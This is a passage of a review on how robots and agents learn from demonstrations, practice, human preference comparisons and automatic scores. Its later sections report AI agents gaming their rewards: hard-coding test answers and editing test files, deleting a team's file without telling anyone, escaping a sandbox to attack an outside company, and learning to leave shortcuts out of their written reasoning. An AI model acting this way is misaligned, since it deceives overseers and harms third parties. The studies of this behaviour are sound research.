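Some robot bodies make even a simple demonstration difficult. Liu, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *ImMimic*, asked operators to pick up a hammer and strike a target with four kinds of robot hand. A camera tracked the operator's own hand, and software converted its movements into commands for the robot. For comparison, people also did the task with their own hands. The last column shows how often a policy succeeded in ten trials after training on five successful robot demonstrations:

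| Hand | Demonstration attempts that succeeded | Successful demonstrations per minute | Policy success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hand | 100% | 2.8 | – |
| Robotiq gripper, two fingers | 48% | 1.05 | 20% |
| Fin Ray gripper, two fingers | 52% | 0.83 | 90% |
| Ability hand, five fingers | 22% | 0.38 | 0% |
| Allegro hand, four fingers | 4% | 0.12 | 0% |

With the Allegro hand, operators needed more than eight minutes to produce one successful demonstration. Adding 100 videos of people using a hammer didn't solve the problem for either hand with more than two fingers. Liu and colleagues trace the failures partly to the hardware, which more demonstrations can't change. The Ability hand's short thumb let its index finger bump into the hammer, and the Allegro hand couldn't grip the heavy hammer firmly enough.

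A robot hand that resembles a human hand doesn't necessarily move like one. When software converted human movements for different robot hands, the two grippers matched the demonstrations more closely on average than the other hands did. The match also depends on how the hand attaches to the arm and how the arm can move.

Operators' success rates are still an imperfect guide to whether a policy can learn a task. Operators using the Robotiq gripper to flip a bagel with a spatula succeeded in only 28% of attempts, but a policy trained on five of those successes and 100 human videos succeeded in all ten of its trials. A policy trained only on successful attempts can do better than its demonstrators if those attempts show a method that the robot can repeat.

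### Practice after imitation

Even a successful demonstration may be a poor standard. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, people took 2.7 seconds to pick up a cube and put it down by hand, but 8 to 16 seconds when they teleoperated a robot. Policies trained on these demonstrations ran at the teleoperated speed. Behaviour cloning does not train a policy to finish faster than its demonstrators, whereas practice with reward does.

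Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) combined demonstrations with a reward function in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, HIL-SERL, starts with a few demonstrations. The robot then practises the real task and receives a reward when an image classifier detects success. A person watches and takes control when the robot gets into trouble, and the system learns from both these corrections and the robot's own attempts.

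On tasks such as inserting computer memory and fitting a timing belt, the robots succeeded almost every time after one to two and a half hours of practice. On average, they succeeded about twice as often as imitation policies trained on the same amount of human data, and finished 1.8 times as fast. Because the amount of human data was equal, the comparison is unusually good evidence for the value of practice. But someone still had to train the success classifier, supervise the robot and arrange for the task to be reset.

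In November 2025, Physical Intelligence applied a similar idea to π*0.6, a large pretrained policy. The company trained it on demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own attempts, which people labelled as successes or failures. A second network learned to estimate how many steps remained before success. Comparing this estimate before and after an action showed whether the action had helped more than expected, and the company trained the policy to favour actions that had.

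The tasks included making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. On some of the hardest ones, practice more than doubled the number of successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Faster movement and fewer failures both increase completions per hour. For example, a robot that takes three minutes per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time completes the task 12 times an hour. If practice cuts the time to two minutes and raises success to 80%, that rises to 24.

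The results show that practice can improve a policy that has already learned from a large collection of demonstrations. But the company tested its own system on tasks it chose, so the results don't show how large the gains would be elsewhere.

### What large pretrained policies have changed

By late 2026, pretraining on many tasks had greatly reduced the number of demonstrations that a robot needs for some new ones. In Cowling's experiment, the advantage of π0.5 over ACT was large at first and then disappeared. Each figure comes from 40 attempts:

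| Demonstrations of the task | ACT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3% | 40% |
| 25 | 28% | 70% |
| 50 | 45% | 68% |
| 100 | 93% | 75% |
| 200 | 88% | 73% |

ACT's lead at 100 and 200 demonstrations may be due to chance. The number of training steps was the same for every number of demonstrations, so π0.5 trained on each demonstration much less often when there were 200 than when there were 12. Longer training might have raised its success rate. Cowling also cites two similar studies in which pretrained policies did better than ACT.

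Pretraining saves little recording time on a task this simple. The demonstrations averaged 17 seconds, so recording 25 instead of 100 saves about 21 minutes, plus the time for resets. Pretraining matters more when demonstrations are long or hard to record. When the Toyota team taught a robot to set a breakfast table, a pretrained policy given 15% of the demonstrations got further through the task than a policy trained from scratch on all of them. The policy trained from scratch never completed the task.

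Pretraining also helped when conditions changed. On three of 16 simulated tasks from its pretraining, the Toyota policy was clearly better than single-task policies. When the team altered the conditions, it was clearly better on ten. Even the success of Lin and colleagues in new rooms depended on a network that had already learned to process images, though not from robot data. When they trained the same network from scratch, the average score for pouring water fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

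A pretrained policy can still fail because of how engineers adapt it. Cowling adjusted only 0.07% of the parameters in π0.5, using a common method that saves memory, and the policy succeeded in four of 110 attempts. Retraining the whole part of the network that produces actions, with the same demonstrations, raised this to 130 of 200. A large policy's poor result may be due more to the training settings than to the demonstrations.

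Precise contact remains difficult for some pretrained policies even on easy tasks. With 25 or more demonstrations, π0.5 reached the felt ball in at least 37 of every 40 attempts but carried it in no more than 31. ACT learned a better grasp from the same 100 demonstrations, so they must have contained enough information to learn one.

Long tasks also remain hard. The Toyota team's most demanding tasks included slicing an apple and fitting a brake rotor to a bicycle. Pretrained policies made more progress on these tasks than policies trained from scratch, but often failed to finish them. The team made the tasks difficult on purpose, so the success rates are useful mainly for comparing the two kinds of policy.

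The clearest remaining limit is on skills that nobody has demonstrated to the robot. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained policy on 50 teleoperated demonstrations of each of four pick-and-place tasks, and it succeeded in 47% and 70% of attempts at those tasks on their two robots. On seven new tasks, including pouring, brushing and lifting a box with both hands, the success rates were 3% and 1%, with 28 attempts per task on each robot. Adding 50 converted human videos of each new task raised the rates to 73% and 47%. The robots could learn the new skills without any teleoperated demonstrations of them, but people still had to demonstrate the skills on video.

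## Experiments on tasks people can judge but not program or perform

A robot can't learn a skill from demonstrations if nobody can demonstrate it. To show a one-legged simulated robot how to do a backflip, a person would have to set the forces at its joints many times a second. Writing a reward function for the backflip is also hard, because the function would have to define how far the robot must turn, how it should land and what counts as falling over. But anyone watching can see whether the robot did a backflip.

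Other tasks are difficult in only one of these ways. People who play the building game Minecraft can build a good-looking house but would struggle to write a formula for one. Drivers can demonstrate how they drive, but this may not be how they want to be driven. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research in which people did not want autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they did.

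Judging a result is easier than defining or producing it. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) point out in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward function in effect defines the best behaviour in every situation that could arise, including ones the designer never thought of. A judge only has to assess the behaviour on the screen. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) note in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* that people who don't know how to do a task can't demonstrate it, but they can still judge it if they can recognise a good outcome.

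### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano and colleagues built the best-known early system for such tasks. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy practises and tries to maximise the reward that a neural network, the reward model, predicts.
2. A person watches pairs of clips from this practice, each one or two seconds long. They choose the better clip, call the two equally good or say that they can't compare them.
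3. The reward model learns from all the answers so far.

Let R(A) be the sum of the rewards that the model gives to the steps in clip A. The model's predicted probability that the person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Training adjusts the model to minimise the total, over all the answers, of

−[μ(A) log P(A over B) + μ(B) log P(B over A)].

Here μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0 if the person chose A, the values are reversed if they chose B, and both are 0.5 if they called the clips equally good. The system discards pairs that the person couldn't compare.

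Suppose the model gives a clip of a half-finished flip a total of 2 and a clip of a fall a total of 1. It then predicts a 73% chance that the person will prefer the half-finished flip. If they do, the loss is 0.31. If they prefer the fall, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two totals closer together or reverses them. In practice, the model allows for a 10% chance that the person answered at random, so that one careless answer doesn't distort the reward too much.

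The one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg after 800. In a racing game, an agent learned from about 1,300 comparisons to drive alongside other cars instead of passing them, although changes in the background confused it. The researchers supplied these comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching videos, so the experiments show that the method can work but do not establish how reliably it works.

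Tasks with a known reward allowed a stricter test. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning with the real reward. Human guidance was sometimes more useful than the real reward. People judging a four-legged robot were asked to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and their choices helped it more than the real reward's bonus for staying upright. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons.

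Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips because people found this much easier to do consistently than scoring them. They chose the clip length to save human time. Longer clips gave less information per frame, and shorter clips took about as long to judge.

### Starting from demonstrations

Ibarz and colleagues combined comparisons with demonstrations on nine Atari games. The agent first learned to imitate an expert game tester, then practised with a reward model trained on up to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program made these comparisons by checking which clip had earned more points, though the agent never saw the score.

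The paper's abstract reports that this method beat imitation alone in seven games. The fuller results list only one exception, Private Eye, where comparisons made performance much worse unless the system also generated some automatically by preferring the expert's clips to the agent's. The agents were "superhuman" in Pong and Enduro only in the sense that they beat the game tester. The tester lost at Pong by an average of eight points, while the agents won by about 19. Still, perfect imitation of the tester could not have produced this result.

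In seven of the nine games, the agent trained on a reward learned from comparisons did worse than a similar agent trained directly on the score, sometimes by a wide margin. In Breakout, for example, it scored 85, compared with 310 for the agent trained on the score. The agent trained on the score had the advantage of receiving it at every step, whereas the comparisons covered less than 1% of the other agent's experience. Still, the results give a designer who can write down the right reward little reason to replace it with comparisons.

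### Freezing the reward model

Christiano and colleagues trained a Pong agent using only comparisons collected early in training. The agent sometimes didn't try to score, which may not be surprising, since its reward model had little data about skilled play.

In a harder test, Ibarz and colleagues stopped updating the reward models from their most successful runs and used each one to train a new agent from scratch. None of the new agents did significantly better than the originals, even though the reward models had already learned from every comparison in the original run, which should have helped. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. As training went on in these three games, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed.

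A frozen reward model has been trained only on comparisons of what earlier agents did. A new agent tries other things, and if the model overrates one of them, training pushes the agent to do it more. If the model is still learning from new comparisons, clips of the bad behaviour soon appear in them, the annotator prefers the other clips, and the predicted reward for that behaviour falls.

This is good evidence against leaving a learned reward unrevised, even after it has trained a successful agent. The reward model at the end of a successful run did not describe the game correctly. The agent had done well partly because the annotator kept correcting the model as new mistakes appeared. Even with revision, scores sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, but persistent exploitation appeared only with frozen models.

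Revising the reward requires someone to be available throughout training. In the runs that used human feedback, annotators labelled new clips about every six hours. Labelling 6,800 comparisons takes about nine hours at the paper's estimate of 750 an hour, but that schedule would spread the work over roughly ten days.

### Minecraft tasks without a reward

Atari games have scores, so researchers can check a learned reward against the real one. The BASALT competitions used four Minecraft tasks that the organisers chose because they expected a reward to be hard to write:

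- find a cave
- make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it
- build a pen beside a village house and get a pair of animals into it
- build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village

Teams received a short description and human demonstrations for each task. They could use any method and up to ten hours of human feedback during training. Judges then watched pairs of videos and chose the agent that had done better.

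*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that none of the top teams used live human feedback. The winners combined hand-written rules with a navigation policy trained on demonstrations and an image classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled pictures. The second-place team applied a form of inverse reinforcement learning to demonstrations alone and scored almost as well.

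The third team trained a reward model on comparisons but ran out of time to collect them from people. It instead used a program that ranked human clips above the agent's, the agent's clips above random behaviour, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted more than 80% of these rankings correctly on every task, but a model can score well on such a test by recognising human play, without learning what makes a waterfall beautiful. The reward model didn't visibly improve the agent's behaviour, so the team submitted a version trained only by imitation.

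The 2022 competition started from a model that had already learned to move around Minecraft. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report scores calculated from the judges' choices, where a higher score means that an agent won more of its comparisons or beat stronger opponents:

| Approach | Average score |
|---|---|
| Two expert human players | 2.43 and 2.17 |
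| Hand-written scripts with learned components (first place) | 0.73 |
| Copying actions from the most similar moment in the demonstrations (second place) | 0.13 |
| Behaviour cloning, supplied by the organisers | −0.32 |
| Two entries built around demonstrations and preference comparisons | −0.36 and −0.38 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

The two entries that used comparisons did about as well as behaviour cloning, and neither competition produced an agent that clearly benefited from comparisons. Demonstrations were more useful, though still far from sufficient. These results don't show that comparisons are useless for these tasks, because the teams also differed in their engineering, and the organisers retrained each finalist for at most four days on one modest graphics processor.

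The best results from learned behaviour now come from a different use of demonstrations. Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, trained a video model on about 2,900 hours of Minecraft play, then on videos of people doing the BASALT tasks. Their system, Mirror, uses this model to predict what the screen should show next. A second network guesses which keys and mouse movements will produce that picture. The agent tries them, records what actually happens and learns from the result, so it needs no reward and no record of the players' actions. This table shows success rates after five hours of practice in the game, with each agent tested in 11 worlds:

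| Task | Behaviour cloning | Mirror | 2022 winner, partly scripted | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 27% | 82% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 0% | 36% | 36% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

A version of Mirror that also learned from recorded actions succeeded in one more world on each of the first two tasks. None of the learned agents, including four recent ones that combine vision and language, built a pen or a house. The scripted agent usually built a house because its programmers had written out the steps for walls, pillars and doors, so it may be possible to script a task even when it has no usable reward.

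These percentages measure only whether an agent completed the task, not the qualities that made it hard to specify. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which published the competition's demonstrations and judgements, reports that in the 2022 judging, for example, the winner came closer to the human players at making a waterfall than at choosing a good location or taking a good picture.

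Judging such long tasks takes much more work than judging two-second clips. The 3,049 comparisons in the dataset took 273 hours, or more than five minutes each. The judges also answered several other questions and explained each choice in writing, so the comparison itself took only part of this time. But they had to watch two whole attempts, and people's own attempts at the house task averaged six and a half minutes. For comparison, the demonstrations for all four tasks last 361 hours.

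### Is comparing easier than demonstrating?

Palan and colleagues asked 15 people to teach a real robot arm to reach a target while avoiding a block and staying close to the table. Each person used two systems. With the first, they gave five demonstrations by controlling the arm from a keyboard, and software inferred a reward. With the second, called DemPref, they gave one demonstration and then answered 15 preference questions.

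Participants thought the DemPref robot did the task better and preferred that system for future use (p = 0.0201 for both). But they didn't rate it as significantly easier (p = 0.297), even though many had struggled with the keyboard controls. Several complained about the wait, since the software took about 45 seconds to work out each question, or more than 11 minutes for all fifteen. One person found it hard to tell what the two movements were meant to show.

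Some of this waiting may be avoidable. The software was searching for the most informative pair of movements, but in experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, choosing clips by the reward model's uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random. Random choice may be less suitable for a robot, however, because it has to learn from 15 answers instead of thousands.

The experiment shows the value of adding comparisons to a demonstration, but not of using comparisons alone. Its demonstrations also used a single arrangement of the target and block, which left the reward ambiguous. In several cases, the software gave too much weight to avoiding the block, so when the block was closer to the robot in a test, the robot didn't reach for the target. Demonstrations with more varied arrangements might have prevented this.

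The clearest saving is in physical effort. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, compared 12 people who answered preference questions with 12 from an earlier study who guided a robot arm by hand. Both groups rated their workload on the same 100-point questionnaire:

| | Preference questions | Guiding the arm by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Physical demand | 3.8 | 31.7 |
| Overall workload | 17.4 | 24.2 |
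| Workload without physical demand | 20.1 | 22.7 |

Only the difference in physical demand was statistically significant. The two groups came from separate studies, so differences between the people or procedures could also have affected the ratings. Choosing between two animations should be less tiring than moving a robot arm, but the results provide no evidence that it takes much less thought.

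Better questions can reduce the mental work. People teaching a robot to carry coffee may watch the angle of the mug and forget how close it comes to someone nearby. When Merker and colleagues told participants which aspect the robot was unsure about, they found the questions easier, reported a lower workload and gave answers that led to a better reward. Some disliked concentrating on one aspect because they didn't know how to weigh it against the others. In simulation, asking only about the neglected aspect eventually stopped helping, also because it left unclear how to weigh that aspect against the others.

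### Feedback that changes with the learner

A teacher might praise a novice robot for getting a cup halfway to the sink but criticise a skilled one for stopping there. In *Interactive learning from policy-dependent human feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found that people's feedback on a decision depends on the learner's current policy.

A fixed reward cannot describe such feedback, because the situation and the action are the same in both cases and must receive the same number. A system that treats each "good" or "bad" as a reward will learn from contradictory data, and one that stores the early praise may keep rewarding the robot for stopping halfway. Adding the learner's skill to the description of the situation would remove the contradiction, but the designer would have to measure that skill and know how the teacher responds to it.

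Comparisons avoid part of this problem, because the person judges two clips against each other rather than against a standard that rises as the learner improves. But people may still prefer behaviour because it seems promising for a beginner. Ibarz and colleagues found that human annotators favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. The annotators meant to help, but their preferences trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so an agent could sometimes gain predicted reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game does not penalise death, and the agent became passive.

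Shaping by people can help. In Enduro, a racing game, Christiano and colleagues found that annotators rewarded any progress towards passing another car. An agent trained on the score rarely passed a car by chance, and the agent trained on the annotators' feedback did better.

### How little a comparison conveys

A choice between two clips carries at most one bit of information, so a person making 750 comparisons an hour provides at most 750 bits in that time, and less when the answers are easy to predict. Many comparisons also produce no preference. In the 2022 BASALT competition, judges declared a draw in 28% of comparisons on the cave task and 44% on the animal pen task.

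A choice also doesn't show how much better the chosen clip is. Ibarz and colleagues point out that a clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100. The reward model can learn the difference only from other pairs that link these values. In Seaquest, players earn points by shooting enemies and by bringing divers to the surface. The comparisons didn't capture how much more the divers were worth, and the agents never learned to surface. They scored about 500, compared with 12,400 for a similar agent trained on the real score.

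People can also judge a clip wrongly because it leaves something out. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of the game Q*bert were confusing, which may be why their agent never finished the first level when people supplied the comparisons. People who rated simulated care robots often couldn't see whether a tool was touching the right place. Even in Atari games, where everything that matters is on the screen, human annotators gave the wrong answer in 5% to 10% of comparisons. This error rate was tolerable in most games but did considerable damage in Montezuma's Revenge.

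On a physical robot, someone also has to decide which bad behaviour is safe to show. Merker and colleagues used animations because arbitrary movements on the real arm would have been dangerous. Filtering out the dangerous movements would have left only acceptable ones, and they cite evidence that reward models trained on only acceptable movements overrate behaviour that people reject.

Demonstrations are often a faster way to begin. The game tester recorded about 18,000 actions in 20 minutes of Montezuma's Revenge, enough time for an annotator to make about 250 comparisons. Agents trained only on comparisons made no progress in this game or in Private Eye, because an agent that starts with random actions almost never does anything worth preferring. Across the nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance, and even a single recorded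 game often helped.

Palan and colleagues found that demonstrations reduced the number of questions needed in simulation too. After one demonstration, the system learned as much about the reward from ten preference questions as it did from 20 to 35 questions without a demonstration, depending on the task. More demonstrations didn't always help. On the robot-arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, the system learned more slowly when it started with three than with one.

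## Reports from deployed and large-scale systems on automatic scoring

Companies that train agents at scale use automatic checks wherever they can because a program, unlike a human annotator, can score attempts without breaks. How well a check works depends on how much of the task it covers.

### Checks that cover the whole task

A program can check each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and it accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. A developer can therefore give a reward of 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else, so an agent gains nothing from a proof that merely looks convincing. AI systems now write long, original proofs that pass this check.

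Rebuilding a program's source code can also be scored automatically. People who buy a video game get machine code, not the readable code that its programmers wrote. An agent can write new source code, translate it into machine code and compare the result with the original. It can do this for one small part of the game at a time, so it gets useful feedback long before it has rebuilt the whole game. *Decompilation on Steroids* (TechSpot, 2026) gives this automatic comparison as the reason the work suits AI agents.

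In both tasks, the designer can define success exactly and test for it easily. Faking success is about as hard as achieving it. The agent's method does not matter either, since a proof is valid even if the agent found it by a lucky guess.

Even these checks leave a little work for people. A proof checker doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. If someone accidentally asks for a proof about every whole number greater than 5 and less than 3, the agent can prove any claim about them, because there are no such numbers. An agent rebuilding a game could paste the original machine code into its source code as a block of raw data, which would match the original perfectly but be no easier to read. But reading one statement, or banning such blocks, takes far less work than checking a long proof or a whole game by hand.

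Ordinary software tests cover less. If a test suite tries a sorting program on three lists, a program that stores the three correct answers will pass without sorting anything. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) built a set of programming problems on which agents could easily do this or edit the test files. They tried to catch the cheating with extra tests that the agent hadn't seen, a program that detected edits to the test files, and a language model as judge. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, while the extra tests helped very little. So the designer may need a second model to judge whether the agent cheated, which removes the main attraction of using automatic tests.

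### The boat race and the catalogue

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes a well-known failure of an automatic score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, ran into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent's average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

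Similar loops occurred in other games. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites earlier work in which agents circled for small repeated rewards in the Atari games Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist. It also cites a hide-and-seek game in which the hiders learned to run away from the seekers forever, until the designers penalised leaving the play area.

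Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, keeps a public catalogue of cases in which agents exploit their reward functions, which had about 60 entries by 2020. Designers can use it as a checklist, and it shows that this happens with many kinds of reward. But people send in failures, usually amusing ones, and nobody records the training runs in which nothing went wrong, so the 60 cases could have come from a hundred runs or a million. The catalogue also can't show whether the problem is getting worse as agents improve, because more people are now training agents and looking for examples.

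### Whether abler agents exploit a flawed reward more

Pan and colleagues tested flawed rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin doses for a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine such rewards and paired each with a "true" reward representing what the designer wanted. They trained agents of different sizes on the flawed rewards and scored them on the true ones. The largest neural networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

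In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden, and the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars that were joining a busy highway. The designer wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. If nine cars slow from 20 to 16 metres per second to let a tenth car in, the average speed is 16. If the tenth car stops on the slip road, the other nine keep going at 20 and the average is 18. Smaller networks learned to join the highway, but larger ones learned to stop, which raised the average speed but left their passengers stuck.

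A developer who tested only small networks would have seen nothing wrong with this reward. Finer control over the cars in a traffic simulation also lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, the flawed and true rewards rose together at first, but longer training then lowered the true reward.

Most of the flawed rewards were not obviously bad. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues examined, they compared the two rewards across 30 trajectories from the same agent and found that trajectories that scored well on one also tended to score well on the other. This limits what designers can learn from testing a reward against recorded behaviour, as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient does. A reward could rank every recording correctly and still fail once a better agent finds behaviour that isn't in the recordings.

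They also tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller policy that people had checked. Each detector they report in detail did poorly on at least one of five tests, and one detector did slightly worse than guessing on the COVID test.

The experiment is good evidence that a reward that is tolerable with a weaker agent can become harmful with a more capable one. It doesn't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose rewards they knew were flawed. Some of their "true" rewards are also debatable. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar more than smaller ones did. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the extra insulin cost more than it saved in hospital visits, but a patient who could afford the insulin might prefer that result.

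One of the flawed rewards even helped. It paid the plane in Riverraid to stay alive while shooting as little as possible, although the game gives points for destroying enemies. Larger networks shot less but survived much longer, and they scored more points because they passed more checkpoints. (Some agents instead exploited a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level.)

### Cheating by current agents

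The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 language models, it gives the share of agent runs that involved cheating on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary the agent should have respected, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

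The exact order of the best models means little. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Companies' models differ in size, data, training tasks and how much later training discourages cheating, so the rates can't be used to rank how well each company writes its training rewards. Companies also seldom publish the rewards they used. Isolating the effect of a reward would require training copies of the same model on the same tasks and changing only the reward.

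EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* shows that models with similar training and similar skill at finding exploits can differ widely in how often they cheat without being told to. The researchers trained two open models on examples of exploits, then tested them on 13 kinds of exploit that weren't in the training data. When told to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still cheated about a quarter of the time, while Qwen 3 32B did so less than 5% of the time.

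An agent may also avoid cheating only while it can succeed without it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with almost no cheating on its standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. A low cheating rate may therefore partly reflect how easy the tasks were for that model.

The same benchmark also provides a cleaner comparison, in which only the environment changed and the models stayed the same. Simple measures to make cheating harder cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed just as many tasks as before. This shows that a designer can prevent much of the cheating by models that have already been trained, but not whether a model trained for weeks in the strengthened environment would find new gaps.

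### When the route matters as well as the result

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found agents cheating on hacking tests that are scored automatically. In these tests, an agent has to break into a simulated computer system and find a "flag", a hidden string of letters and numbers. The flag is quick to check and very hard to guess, but an agent can also get it by looking up a published solution or attacking the computer that runs the test. Unlike a proof, which is valid however the agent finds it, the flag is useful evidence of hacking skill only if the agent gets it by the intended route.

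All five models that the institute tested tried to cheat. The Chinese news article *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. The models didn't always admit it when asked. The institute thinks the differences depend largely on how developers train the models, including training meant to make them behave well, and not only on their capability.

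AISI used a language model to search the records for cheating, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its own figures show what its detection tool found and are not an absolute claim about any model's behaviour. A model that hides its cheating well could look better on such a test than one that cheats less but openly.

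Cheating on a test can also harm people uninvolved in it. In July 2026, according to Faisal, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their isolated system and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but a flawed score clearly has worse consequences when the agent has real internet access than when it is steering a boat in a game.

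### A penalty on written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and often mention a shortcut as they take it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, models gave an explicit justification in 72% of the episodes in which they cheated. A developer could read this reasoning to catch shortcuts, and might be tempted to penalise the model whenever it mentions one.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solutions with the marks of a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

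Those last two figures are shares of the shortcuts, not of all the model's attempts. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, the model would have taken about 11 without mentioning them at the start and 46 at the end. The number it mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, so someone who relied on the written reasoning would have seen slightly fewer shortcuts even though the total had risen.

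In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty taught the model not to mention them, but weaker evidence that it led to more shortcuts, which might have become more common anyway. The run was also small, and no production model came out of it.

The designers wanted fewer shortcuts, but their score also rewarded fewer mentions of them. The humanoid policies that earned high benchmark rewards exploited the same kind of gap between the score and what the designers wanted, but anyone who watched those policies could see it. Here the penalty damaged the evidence a person would have used to notice the shortcuts.

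### Choosing between research proposals

No program can check whether a research idea is worth pursuing. The usual test is whether experienced researchers think so, and they often disagree.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well language models predict such judgements. They had a model write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, discussed it in pairs and then revised their scores.

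At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among revised judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident. The final benchmark keeps only confident judgements in which the two scores differ by at least two points. It has 92 pairs, and other researchers agree with its answers an estimated 77% of the time.

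The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal in 60% of these pairs, and most of the others did no better than chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the study is stronger evidence that models trail the experts than of how the models rank against each other.

The human figure is also an estimate, because Baig and colleagues often had to combine scores from two people who had each rated only one proposal in the pair. On the 50 pairs for which one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. All these figures describe fairly clear cases. When researchers found proposals hard to tell apart, they shared hardly any standard that a model could match.

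Some of the models' mistakes came from giving too much weight to how well each proposal answered its question, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has tested for. The models did this even though their instructions included the researchers' rubric, which said not to focus on it. This error mattered less when two proposals answered different questions, and Fable 5 was right on 69% of those 74 pairs. That implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

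Reversing the order of two proposals can also change a model's judgment of them. In *TASTE*, this shifted the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), which tested 14 models on 502 choices from research and engineering, counts an answer as correct only if the model gives it in both orders. If a developer used such a model to supply rewards, part of the reward would depend on which proposal came first.

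Both the people and the models might do better with more time. A commenter on the online summary of *TASTE* worked out that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion, and pointed out that the models couldn't search the web.

### Rubrics and learned scores

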